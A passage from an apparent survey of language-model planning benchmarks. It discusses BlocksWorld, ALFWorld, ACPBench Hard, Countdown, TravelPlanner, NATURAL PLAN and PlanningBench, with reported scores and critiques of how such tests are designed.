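The 500 training problems of each size yielded about 810,000 examples in total, because the method produces two examples per block, one for taking it off and one for stacking it. With only 30 training problems of each size, the model still solved 92% of the single-tower problems with 40 blocks, but with 5 of each size it solved none of them.

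The success shows that a small model can learn to carry out a known procedure almost perfectly. It isn't evidence that the model could have found the procedure itself, because every training example followed it. The procedure also moves blocks that are already in the right place. In the paper's worked example with six blocks, the model "moves" the bottom block of the starting tower to the table, where it already is, and then does the same with the block that will be at the bottom of the goal tower.

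The paper gives a mathematical argument for hiding the earlier steps. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong with probability *ε* at each step, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability at most *c*. If *p* is the long-run probability of being wrong, then *ε*(1 − *p*) must balance a recovery rate of at most *cp*, which gives

*p* ≥ *ε* / (*c* + *ε*).

An illegal action permanently invalidates a BlocksWorld plan. Unless the model can erase it, *c* is 0 and a long enough plan is certain to fail. Hiding the earlier steps keeps *ε* from growing as the text gets longer, but it doesn't remove this problem. The proof that *ε* would otherwise grow assumes a model with a single attention layer and a text that lengthens without limit, so it doesn't predict how quickly a large model would get worse.

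The trained model couldn't generalize beyond the sizes and names in its training data. Replacing even one block's name with an unfamiliar one made it fail. The rules treat all blocks alike, so renaming one would not affect a planner that had learned the rules in general form.

### Transfer to other problems

A model can learn to solve small BlocksWorld problems without learning rules that apply to larger ones. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) represents four-block BlocksWorld as a graph of 73 numbered states, with a link wherever one action leads from one state to another. The model trains on a small part of the graph and then has to find paths between states. A model that knew the whole graph could solve every four-block problem, but that knowledge wouldn't help with five blocks, which have 501 states.

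Transfer to other domains is harder still. After training on ten domains, the model in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* solved 82.9% of new problems from those domains but none of 500 problems from two others, one about planetary rovers and one called Briefcase. Its plans for the new domains were well formed and rarely broke a rule, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. Rewards from VAL did not change this result. The random-walk models failed in much the same way on larger BlocksWorld problems.

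The researchers acknowledge that a larger model or a wider range of training domains might do better. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* reports a large gain on Mystery BlocksWorld and improvements on tests of logic, trip planning and scheduling that weren't part of the training. That system trains separate roles for proposing, judging and editing an answer, so its gains on other tests may come from better checking and revision, without any general improvement in planning.

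A high score after training also doesn't show what the model could do before. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Qwen3-4B went from solving none of the problems to solving half of them after training, but the initial zero is hard to interpret because the untrained model also had to use an unfamiliar answer format. Emami and colleagues caution that their probing results may not apply to much larger models. Outside researchers can't run the same probes on commercial models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro because they can't access the models' internal activity.

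## ALFWorld and other interactive tests

In most BlocksWorld tests, the model reads a full description of the blocks and writes its whole plan before anything moves. In an interactive test, the model acts as an agent, choosing one action at a time and seeing the result before choosing the next. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in simulated rooms, is one of the most widely used interactive tests. As in BlocksWorld, a program checks the result. The two tests differ mainly in how much the agent knows at the start and in the consequences of a mistake.

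### Household tasks in words and pictures

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combined two existing systems, ALFRED and TextWorld. ALFRED is a collection of tasks in a simulated 3D home, where the agent sees images and moves like a robot. TextWorld runs text adventure games. Shridhar and colleagues described each ALFRED scene in PDDL and had TextWorld turn it into a game, so that every task exists in both forms. They wanted agents to learn in text, where training was about seven times as fast, and then apply what they had learned to the 3D home. Their own agent, BUTLER, completed 37% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms in the text version, but only 10% in the 3D version.

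In the text version, the agent types commands such as "go to desk 1". There are six types of task:

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it somewhere | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Hold an object and turn on a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object in a sink, then put it somewhere | 650 | 27 | 31 |
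| Heat & Place | Heat an object in the microwave, then put it somewhere | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Cool an object in the fridge, then put it somewhere | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of the same kind in one place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The 120 rooms are kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. "Seen" test games use rooms from the training games with the objects moved, while "unseen" ones use new rooms. This distinction matters for agents trained on ALFWorld, but all the rooms are new to a general language model without that training.

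The game ends with the message "You won!" as soon as the goal holds, or in failure after 50 actions. In the 3D version, Shridhar and colleagues also gave partial credit for each condition met. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, the three conditions are that the agent has heated something, that a potato is on the countertop, and that the agent has heated a potato and put it there. A cold potato on the countertop earns a third of the credit.

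### A short episode

One of the paper's examples takes place in a bathroom, and the task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. The opening text lists 17 places, including six drawers, two sinks and a countertop, but not what is in them. The agent then takes nine actions:

1. Go to drawer 5, which is closed.
2. Open it and find a candle.
3. Close it.
4. Go to the countertop, where there are two cloths, a bottle of soap and a candle.
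5. Take cloth 1.
6. Go to sink 1.
7. Clean the cloth.
8. Go to the bathtub.
9. Put the cloth in it, which wins the game.

The agent could have finished in six actions if it had known where the cloths were. Planning could not have revealed their location, though a good guess about where cloths are kept in a bathroom might have sent it to the countertop first. In an ordinary BlocksWorld problem, the description contains everything needed to find a shortest plan, so a solver can in principle avoid every wasted action.

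### Comparison with BlocksWorld

A tester can check success as exactly in ALFWorld as in BlocksWorld. TextWorld keeps the state of the game in PDDL and updates it after each command, so a tester can check intermediate states too. *NeSyPr* (2025) describes a version in which both observations and actions are in PDDL, with optimal plans from a symbolic planner for 549 training tasks. Most ALFWorld papers report only the share of games won, although checking whether the agent tracks the state correctly would also be useful. According to *Reflexion* (2023), agents in failed games often acted as if they were holding an object when they weren't.

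The agent can see much less than in BlocksWorld. It knows which pieces of furniture are in the room, but has to visit each one, and sometimes open it, to learn what is there. It therefore has to decide where to look and remember what it has found.

Testers differ in how much they tell the agent about the rules. A BlocksWorld prompt usually gives the preconditions and effects of all four actions. One ALFWorld prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) briefly describes eleven commands but leaves out that the agent must take the cloth to the sink before cleaning it. The prompt in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) does include the rule that the agent has to go to a thing before using it. The code that Shridhar and colleagues distribute can also supply a list of every currently allowed command, so the agent doesn't have to work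 out the preconditions. BUTLER didn't use this list. Earlier versions had used it and failed every task in the 3D home.

Shridhar and colleagues intended everyday knowledge to be useful in ALFWorld. An agent that knows apples are usually in kitchens and that sinks are for washing has less to discover. In BlocksWorld, the prompt contains everything the solver needs, so testers can rename the actions to see whether a model depends on familiar words. The same change in ALFWorld would remove useful information. An agent that didn't know which object was the microwave would have to find out by experiment, so a lower score wouldn't be evidence of weak planning.

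ALFWorld's difficulty is also harder to raise in a controlled way. A BlocksWorld generator can add blocks or deadlocks indefinitely, but ALFWorld is a fixed collection of games. More furniture makes the search longer without making the plan more complicated. Once the agent knows where everything is, it needs about four to eight actions, plus any needed to open containers, and the order is nearly always obvious. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports that Pick Two & Place was the hardest task type for all three models tested, but even there the two objects don't get in each other's way as blocks do.

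Agents can undo most legal actions in both tests, for instance by putting an object back. Shridhar and colleagues left out ALFRED's slicing tasks, which require an irreversible action. An illegal action makes the whole plan invalid in a written BlocksWorld test, but in ALFWorld the game returns "Nothing happens" and the agent loses only one of its 50 actions.

### From ReAct to the scores of 2026

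The best-known early result with a language model comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to write occasional thoughts between its actions, such as a list of subgoals or the likely places for a lamp. Each prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of task as the test game. The model won 71% of the 134 unseen games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average across the six. Without the thoughts, it won 45% with the best prompt.

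These results helped make ALFWorld a standard test for agents. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct helps only when the examples in the prompt closely resemble the problem being solved.

*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports results for much smaller models trained with its reinforcement learning method, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won 90.1% of games and one with 7 billion won 96.1%.

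Improving the software around a model can have a similar effect without changing the model. In the Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 studied records of failed games and rewrote the agent's prompts, tools and control program over several rounds. A game counted as solved if the agent won at least one of two attempts.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Games solved after tuning |
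|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 97.8% | 131 of 134 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.0% | 97.0% | 130 of 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 127 of 134 |

The team measured these gains on the same 134 games it used for tuning and reported the best round, so the software may have adapted to those games. Still, a small open model finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three models finished within four games of one another.

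A model's score also varies greatly with the set-up. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B with a ReAct prompt won 14.9% of games on the first attempt and 24.6% with five attempts, less than half its score in *HarnessX* before tuning. Gemma-4-26B won 96% of the Pick & Place games and none of the cleaning, heating, cooling or lamp games. A lamp game takes no more actions than a Pick & Place game, and cleaning, heating or cooling adds only two, so the model probably struggled with the commands for appliances and lamps rather than with planning.

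Papers differ in how many actions they allow before a game ends. *ReSkill* (2026) keeps the original limit of 50, *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) uses 30, and *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses 25. An agent that searches the room slowly but carefully may succeed under a longer limit and fail under a shorter one.

The text version therefore doesn't separate strong agents well once researchers have trained them or tuned their software for it, but the visual version still does to some extent. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 20 visual ALFWorld tasks and 20 similar ones from ALFRED. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 of the 40 and GPT-6 Astra 29, while three open-weight models completed between 4 and 8 each. The models could write code to carry out several actions at once, but they had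 only eight rounds. A failure may mean that a model misread an image or ran out of rounds, so these scores measure more than planning.

### A script that wins every unseen game

A high score on the text version is also weaker evidence of intelligent exploration than it seems. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a fixed script that visits furniture in order of how often it contained the target object in the training games. At each stop, the script checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a standard recipe for the type of task, such as take, clean and place. The script won all 134 unseen games, in an average of 9.7 actions, and 138 of the 140 seen ones.

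A second script ignored the descriptions of the room and read only the list of allowed commands. It also won every unseen game, because the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the agent is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is in it.

Chen and Chen then changed the game to find out what agents were relying on. They tested several models, including GiGPO-7B, which other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning:

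| Change to the game | Script that reads descriptions | Script that reads the command list | GiGPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Descriptions removed | Not tested | Not tested | 74.6% |
| False "take" commands added to the list | 100% | 18.7% | 83.6% |
| Both of these changes | Not tested | Not tested | 23.9% |
| 30% of the actions that handle objects have no effect | 33.6% | Not tested | 87.3% |

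GiGPO-7B could win most games using either source of information alone, but it rarely retried a failed action immediately. It did so in only 13 of the 403 cases where an action had no effect and the game returned "Nothing happens". It usually detected the failure later, when the next step turned out to be impossible, and needed an average of 7.4 extra actions per game. A script that repeated failed actions won every unseen game with fewer than two extra actions on average. Chen and Chen acknowledge that such failures never occurred in the model's training, so it may have lacked practice with them.

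The scripts show that ALFWorld has a simple general solution, as BlocksWorld does. The models' success still has some value, because a general language model has to work out the recipes and search order that Chen and Chen wrote into the scripts. But the test can't show whether an agent could handle a task that has no such recipe.

In other text games, the order of actions matters more. In TextCraft, which *Multi²* (2026) compares with ALFWorld, the agent makes an item from ingredients it may have to make first, with recipes nested up to four levels deep. In ScienceWorld, agents carry out simple experiments, such as heating or mixing substances. ScienceWorld gives points for partial progress, whereas tests such as those in *ReflAct* (2025) score ALFWorld only by whether the agent completes the task.

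### BlocksWorld with tools

In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) built an interactive BlocksWorld simulator that a model operates through tool calls, which are requests to an outside program. Separate tools give the rules, report the current state, check a proposed plan without carrying it out, and perform each of the four standard actions. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software, so other researchers can connect their own agents.

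The 50 scenarios have 3 to 20 blocks, and their solutions take roughly 4 to 80 steps. The table has room for only three to six stacks. There are ten scenarios in each of five categories:

1. **Basic:** the agent can solve the problem without moving any block to a temporary position.
2. **Temporary moves:** some blocks have to go somewhere else before they can reach their final positions.
3. **Impossible:** no valid plan exists.
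4. **Block sizes:** a block may not go on top of a smaller one.
5. **Hidden blocks:** the agent can see the names of only the top two blocks in each stack.

Jobs and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, once on each scenario. They told it to get the rules and the state, make a plan, check and correct it, carry it out, and confirm that it had reached the goal.

| Category | Success rate | Average time | Average planning attempts | Average cost |
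|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 76 seconds | 1.1 | $0.08 |
| Temporary moves | 70% | 290 seconds | 1.7 | $0.30 |
| Impossible | 100% | 125 seconds | 1.8 | $0.08 |
| Block sizes | 70% | 732 seconds | 2.2 | $0.50 |
| Hidden blocks | 60% | 676 seconds | 3.1 | $0.63 |

All 50 scenarios cost about $16. With only ten scenarios per category, the difference between 80% and 60% is two scenarios, so the success rates are weak evidence about which category is hardest. Time and cost show more clearly that block sizes and hidden blocks required extra work.

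The agent recognised every impossible scenario, whereas o1-preview had correctly identified only 27 of 100 impossible PlanBench instances. But o3 also declared some solvable problems impossible, particularly when blocks had different sizes. A model that called problems impossible too readily would do well in the impossible category, so o3's score there needs to be read alongside its errors on solvable problems.

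Surprisingly, o3 failed two of the ten basic scenarios when it could check its plans before acting. The checking tool confirms that the actions are legal, but legal actions may not reach the goal. Jobs and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes broke a rule while carrying out a plan or stopped too early.

The hidden-block category is the closest to ALFWorld, because the agent may have to move things to discover what is there. The checking tool could make this easier than intended if it tests plans against the true state. An agent could then guess a hidden block's name, propose a plan that uses it, and learn from the reply whether the guess was right. ALFWorld's list of allowed commands reveals hidden information in much the same way.

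### What feedback adds and what it makes easier

Tests that give feedback can show whether an agent can explore, notice that something has gone wrong and change its plan. PlanBench's replanning task covers only part of this, because the prompt includes a description of what has changed. In one of Huang and colleagues' ALFRED tasks, the agent had to wash a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub's basin. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash put the soap on the outer part of the bathtub and stopped, with only one of the three goal conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, but then picked the soap up and moved it to the basin. A test that accepted only one complete plan would have failed both models.

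An agent in ALFWorld can't write a complete plan in advance because it doesn't know where the objects are, whereas a model in ordinary BlocksWorld needs no feedback if it makes no mistakes. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a set-up in which the model writes a final list of subtasks in response to one prompt, with no later replanning. The sample plan begins with "locate the mug", which leaves the model to work out all the searching later. The prompt for carrying out the plan includes an instruction to ignore any subtask that doesn't fit what the model finds.

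For a model that does make mistakes, feedback can make a long problem much easier. As calculated earlier, a model that gets each action right 95% of the time completes a 38-action plan in one answer only 14% of the time. Now suppose that all its wrong actions are illegal, that an illegal action has no effect, and that the model can try again with the same chance of success. For a plan of *L* actions, each with a chance *p* of being right, the average number of attempts it needs is

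*L* / *p*,

or 40 in this case. It will almost certainly finish within 50 attempts, although it is no better at choosing actions than before.

Real agents benefit less than this, because they don't always respond sensibly to failure. BUTLER tended to repeat a failed command, because the reply "Nothing happens" didn't indicate what was wrong. When Shridhar and colleagues let it try alternative commands after a failure, its score on unseen games rose from 22% to 37%. A wrong action can also be legal, and then the agent has to realise for itself that it has made things worse.

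More detailed feedback leaves the agent less to work out itself. ALFWorld usually reports only that an action failed, while Jobs and colleagues' checking tool identifies the first illegal action and explains which rule it breaks. Their agent can also check the current state at any time, so it doesn't have to keep track of the blocks while carrying out a plan. A good score with these tools is therefore weak evidence that the model could track 20 blocks on its own.

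But information about the current situation isn't always enough. Yao and colleagues replaced ReAct's free-form thoughts with frequent notes on the state of the room and the current subgoal. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, because the model often misjudged when it had finished a subgoal or what to do next.

To measure how much feedback helps, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems with and without feedback. Jobs and colleagues' simulator would suit this, since the tester could withhold the checking tool or accept only one complete plan. However, Jobs and colleagues tested o3 only with all the tools available.

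## Other written planning benchmarks

ALFWorld hides information from the agent, but once the agent has found everything, the order of actions is nearly always obvious. Other benchmarks keep the written format of BlocksWorld and address different weaknesses. ACPBench Hard covers 13 domains and tests parts of planning separately. In Countdown, even a valid solution can be hard to find. TravelPlanner, NATURAL PLAN and PlanningBench add everyday constraints such as budgets and deadlines.

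### ACPBench Hard

A failed plan often doesn't show which skill the model lacked. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses eight kinds of question that a classical planner has to answer while it works, with 130 questions of each kind. The questions come from PDDL domains that include BlocksWorld, Logistics and a version of ALFWorld.

One Logistics question gives the positions of two trucks, an aeroplane and four packages, and asks what changes when package p3 is loaded into truck t1 at location l1-0. The correct answer is that p3 is now in t1 and no longer at l1-0. A model that leaves out either change, or adds a third, scores zero.

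Each kind of question has its own checking program. The table shows how each program works. It also gives scores for o1-preview, from the original tests, and for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | How a program checks the answer | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are allowed now? | Compares it with the complete list | 44% | 39.2% |
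| What would this action change? | Compares it with the complete list | 89% | 76.2% |
| Which fact can never become true? | Looks it up, or has a planner try to make it true | 66% | 56.9% |
| Which action can never become possible? | Looks it up, or has a planner try to make it possible | 12% | 6.9% |
| Which step of this plan is the first illegal one? | Compares the step numbers | 26% | 93.1% |
| Which steps could this plan do without? | Executes the shortened plan | 46% | Not given |
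| What must become true on the way to the goal? | Has a planner look for a plan that avoids it | 56% | 53.8% |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | Compares the shortest plans before and after it | 80% | Not given |

The Sussman anomaly, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, illustrates several of these. The only actions allowed at the start are unstacking C and picking up B. Unstacking C brings the goal closer, because it cuts the shortest remaining plan from six actions to five, while picking up B lengthens that plan to seven. "A is on A" can never become true, and "A is clear" must become true in every plan, since the hand can't lift A otherwise.

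To check whether a fact must become true in every plan, the program changes the problem so that any action producing the fact also makes the goal impossible. If a planner still finds a plan, the fact wasn't necessary. This check can be as hard as planning itself, so Kokel and colleagues store as many answers as they can in advance.

A later version of ACPBench made the test harder by removing the answer options. The original used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but a planner has no list of answers to choose from. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models correctly answered 63% of the yes-or-no questions about impossible actions, which is poor because guessing gets about half of them right. When the models had to name an impossible action themselves, they were correct 2.8% of the time.

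Some low scores have less to do with planning. When o1-preview gave the wrong number for the first illegal step, it was off by one 86% of the time. Accepting those answers would raise its score from 26% to about 90%.

Huang and colleagues also looked for patterns across three families of open-weight models. They estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly as

*σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) · *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂),

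where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are two abilities of the model, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the difficulty of the question for each ability, and *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The formula multiplies two probabilities, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. One ability involves applying the rules to a single action, and it improved with model size and with written reasoning. The other involves working out what is possible anywhere in the state space, and it hardly improved at all.

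The evidence for two separate abilities is modest. The formula predicted 86.1% of unseen results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a version with a single ability. An experiment gives the two-ability version some support. Qwen3.5-27B's score on facts that can never become true rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when the prompt included the complete set of reachable facts. When the model had to write a program to compute that set, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. But the model still failed 30% of the time when given the complete set, so it also has trouble using the information.

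If the distinction holds, BlocksWorld mainly tests the first ability. The hand can turn any arrangement of blocks into any other, so a solver rarely has to check whether a goal can be reached.

The newer scores come from models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may do much better. IBM, which maintains the benchmark, says that the larger open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did decently on the questions that came with answer options but struggled with the open-ended ones.

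### Countdown

Countdown takes its name from a British television game. The solver receives a list of numbers and must combine them into a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* (Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan, 2025) proposes as a planning benchmark a version in which the solver must use every number exactly once. In one of its examples, the numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the target is 24. A solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 − 4 = 4, then 4 × 6 = 24.

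A program can check the answer by doing the arithmetic and confirming that each step uses two numbers that are still available. Every step replaces two numbers with one, so a solution for *n* numbers always takes *n* − 1 steps. Every valid solution is therefore also a shortest one, which is not true in BlocksWorld.

The difficulty comes from the choices. With *k* numbers left, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives at most six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. That makes at most 3*k*(*k* − 1) possible steps. Starting with four numbers, the solver can reach at most

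1 + 36 + 36 · 18 + 36 · 18 · 6 = 4,573 states.

Countdown with six numbers has at most about 25 million states, fewer than BlocksWorld with ten blocks, but it has no method comparable to putting every block on the table and then building the goal. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses the six-number game to study models' reasoning, counts almost 31 million ways to order, bracket and combine one set of six numbers.

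Katz and colleagues say that Countdown is NP-complete, meaning that its solutions are easy to check and that it is NP-hard, like optimal planning in BlocksWorld. The proof in the August 2025 version of their paper starts from the problem of splitting whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, and replaces each number *x* with e^*x* so that multiplying the new numbers adds the old ones. But e^*x* is generally not a whole number, and their definition of the game allows only whole numbers, so the proof doesn't work as written, though the result may still be true.

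Their experiments are better evidence that the game is hard, and they show that more numbers don't always make it harder. A general planner and several simple search programs solved small problems, failed on many with between 7 and 17 numbers, and then did better again on larger ones. The researchers couldn't explain the improvement, but a long list may offer so many routes to the target that a search soon finds one. A model that does as well with 20 numbers as with 10 hasn't necessarily learned to handle harder problems.

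The choice of target can also make a problem harder. Katz and colleagues' generator makes many random calculations from the same list and picks the least common result as the target, which leaves fewer solutions. *Frontier Learning* (2026), a study of how to choose training problems, also varies the size of the numbers and the range of targets.

In the 2025 tests, no prompting method solved more than 40% of the four-number problems, or 10% of the larger ones, even with five attempts at each. The 40% came from Llama 3.1 405B with Tree of Thoughts, a method that has the model propose and compare several partial solutions. The same set-up solved 90% of problems from the 24 Game, which always uses four numbers and a target of 24. The researchers suspect memorization, because the 24 Game problems came from a public website. But their generator was designed to pick rare targets, so the new problems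 were probably harder as well as unfamiliar.

All three models in the study did much better at writing a search program than at searching themselves. Each wrote a working program after about four calls on average. None of them was a reasoning model, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. More recent results also come from weak models. In October 2026, *Breaking Diffusion* reported 44.4% on five-number problems for a small model trained specially for the game, compared with 7.4% for a fine-tuned LLaMA-13B.

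### TravelPlanner and NATURAL PLAN

In TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, a language model must write a complete itinerary. A typical request gives a home city, a destination, dates and a budget, and the plan must include transport, meals, sights and a place to stay. Programs check whether the plan meets the user's requirements, such as the budget, and follows some common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant. Longer trips, more cities and more requirements make the task harder.

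On TravelPlanner, an agent using GPT-4 met all the constraints for 0.6% of requests in 2024. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters met them all in 28.85% of cases, and in 46.86% after training on other planning problems. These results may not be directly comparable, because TravelPlanner can be run with the agent looking up flights and hotels or with that information in the prompt.

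Google DeepMind's NATURAL PLAN (2024) provides the information needed to solve each problem. It has three kinds of task: planning trips, arranging to meet several friends in one day, and finding a time for a meeting. In a trip problem, the model might have to find a route through several European cities using only direct flights, spending a fixed number of days in each city and meeting a friend in one of them between certain dates. A program compares the answer with a reference solution. Adding cities makes the problem harder. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of the trip problems, and no model solved more than 5% of those with ten cities. These scores are too old to indicate how current models would do.

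In the Countdown paper, Katz and colleagues dismiss travel planning as too fuzzy for rigorous evaluation. That is too harsh on the parts with definite answers, since a program can add up prices or confirm that a direct flight exists as reliably as VAL can check a BlocksWorld plan. The criticism fits the common-sense rules better, because someone has to decide which ones to include, and an itinerary that satisfies them all can still be unpleasant for the traveler.

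### PlanningBench

PlanningBench, which is separate from PlanBench, covers more than 30 kinds of practical problem, such as scheduling nurses' shifts, timetabling exams and planning delivery routes. The prompt contains all the information needed to solve the problem. One language model writes each problem and a checklist for marking answers, and another tries to solve the problem. If the solver meets every requirement, the next version has harder constraints. Basic constraints include capacity limits and time windows, while harder ones may require a backup plan or an explanation of why no plan can work. People then correct the problems. In one batch they checked, 13.85% had faults in the underlying information, such as a missing rule.

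Zhao and colleagues give the example of a factory with one production line. It has to complete six orders, totalling 70 batches, over three days with two shifts a day. Each shift can handle 12 batches, so the six shifts have room for only two more. Raw material arrives each morning, and the total delivered is exactly what the orders need. The plan should first minimise late batches and then spread the work as evenly as possible. The reference solution has no late batches and puts 11 or 12 in every shift.

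A model's answer to this problem was wrong because it left one batch unfinished. The published list of its errors also wrongly includes using 177 kg of material on the third day when only 174 kg was available. The model had used only 185 of the 194 kg delivered on the second day, and the problem doesn't state that leftovers spoil, so 183 kg was available on the third day. A validator that tracked the stock would have avoided this mistake.

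For the main results, the language model GPT-OSS-120B compared each answer with the checklist. The test has 467 problems:

| Model | All requirements met | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 63.17% | 92.35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.25% | 88.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.07% | 74.04% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.27% | 30.11% |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap between the two columns as a failure to combine sensible local decisions into a consistent plan. Independent errors could produce the same gap, since a model that meets each requirement 92.35% of the time would meet all of a set of six about 62% of the time. GPT-5.4's score did fall as checklists grew, from 63.4% with two to six items to 40.0% with 15 or more.

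The researchers also sorted the failures by cause. Wrong calculations and assignments accounted for 61% to 84% of errors, depending on the model, and losing track of the state for 5% to 11%. The researchers gave each failure only one label, but the categories overlap, since a model that loses track of how much material is left will also make a wrong assignment.

### The case against relying on BlocksWorld

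All these benchmarks respond to limitations of BlocksWorld. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) warn against drawing conclusions about planning in general from a domain where valid plans are so easy to construct. A model with a perfect score on BlocksWorld may have learned a single procedure that would not help it in Countdown.

Testers can partly answer this by requiring shortest plans for instances with overlapping deadlocks, which no known method solves quickly. An easy method also helps testers diagnose failures, because when a model fails a problem that needs no search, they can rule out the difficulty of the search as the cause. *SokoBench* (2026) takes this approach with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, measuring accuracy in corridors of different lengths. Accuracy fell quickly as the corridors got longer, mainly because the models repeated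 the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. That fault would be hard to isolate in a factory schedule with a dozen interacting constraints.

Familiarity with the domain is harder to deal with. Katz and colleagues cite a study which found that frontier models had memorised PDDL files from public domains. Generating new instances doesn't make the rules less familiar, and Katz and colleagues doubt that renamed domains are a reliable test. The best defence of BlocksWorld is that familiarity should help a model. Failure is then more informative, because it can't be due to a lack of exposure to the domain, although success is less impressive.

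A third complaint about BlocksWorld is that the solver can see everything and every action works as described. This is also true of ACPBench Hard, Countdown and PlanningBench, so switching to one of them wouldn't help. A tester can instead add uncertainty to BlocksWorld while keeping the rest of the problem the same, as Jobs and colleagues did by hiding the names of the lower blocks.

BlocksWorld also has no budget, deadline or competing preferences, which make many everyday plans difficult. A tester could add some of these and still check plans exactly. A limit on the number of actions already works as a simple deadline. PDDL has extensions for durations, quantities and preferences, and VAL can check the first two, so the hand could, for example, have a battery that runs down with each lift. The result would still be a toy problem, and it wouldn't test whether a model can read a manager's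 untidy request and work out what matters. PlanningBench comes closer to testing that.

### Recommendations for more rigorous tests

*Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* argues that researchers working with language models are repeating mistakes that the planning field made and corrected decades ago. Katz and colleagues' main recommendations are:

- **Say which problem the planner solves.** Finding any plan, finding a cheapest plan and finding a plan as fast as possible are different tasks, and comparisons between planners built for different tasks mean little.
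- **Define the problem and check the answers exactly.** Researchers should specify the states, actions and solutions, and use a reliable validator that is separate from the planner. Katz and colleagues doubt that language models are dependable judges of plans.
- **Generate new instances.** Public generators exist for more than 50 domains. Tests should cover many domains and increase in difficulty.
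- **Make sure that test problems really differ from training problems.** Two instances can be identical except for the names of the blocks. More blocks may not help either. If no plan is longer than ten actions, a 20-block problem never requires moving more than five of them.
- **Report the conditions.** These include the planner's exact settings, the hardware, the limits on time and memory, and the number of calls to the language model.
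- **Give credit for cheaper plans where any valid plan counts.** The planning competitions award *c*\*/*c* for each solved instance, where *c* is the cost of the plan and *c*\* is the cost of the cheapest plan that any competitor found.
- **Avoid introducing a new method and a new dataset in the same paper,** because the dataset may favour the method.

Following this advice would have prevented some of the problems described earlier, such as the near-identical instances in PlanBench and the unequal time limits in Bohnet and colleagues' comparison of Gemini with LAMA.

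Counting how often a language model finds an optimal plan can reveal how the model works, as it did when Gemini 3 Pro missed the shortcuts in Interleaved Harvest. Katz and colleagues consider this count meaningless for any planner that can't guarantee an optimal plan. Their advice is sensible for a competition between planners that promise optimal plans, but it goes too far for language models.

The same researchers' benchmarks don't fully meet these standards. ACPBench Hard is a fixed, public set of questions, so its answers could end up in training data. The Countdown paper introduced a new dataset, and AutoToS performed best on it. Two of the paper's three authors had helped develop AutoToS, though they had published it earlier.

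### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Source of problems | Checking | Intermediate states | What the solver can see | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | Generator, unlimited | Validator, exact | A program can compute every one | Everything | Very low |
| PlanBench | Generator and sentence templates, with fixed public sets | VAL for plans | Computable; one task asks for the state after a series of actions | Everything | Low |
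| ALFWorld | Fixed set of games | The game tests whether the goal holds | The game records them, but most papers don't score them | Only what the agent has found | Moderate: simplified household tasks |
| ACPBench Hard | Fixed set of 1,040 questions, generated from 13 domains | A separate program for each kind of question | Tested directly, one action at a time | Everything | Low |
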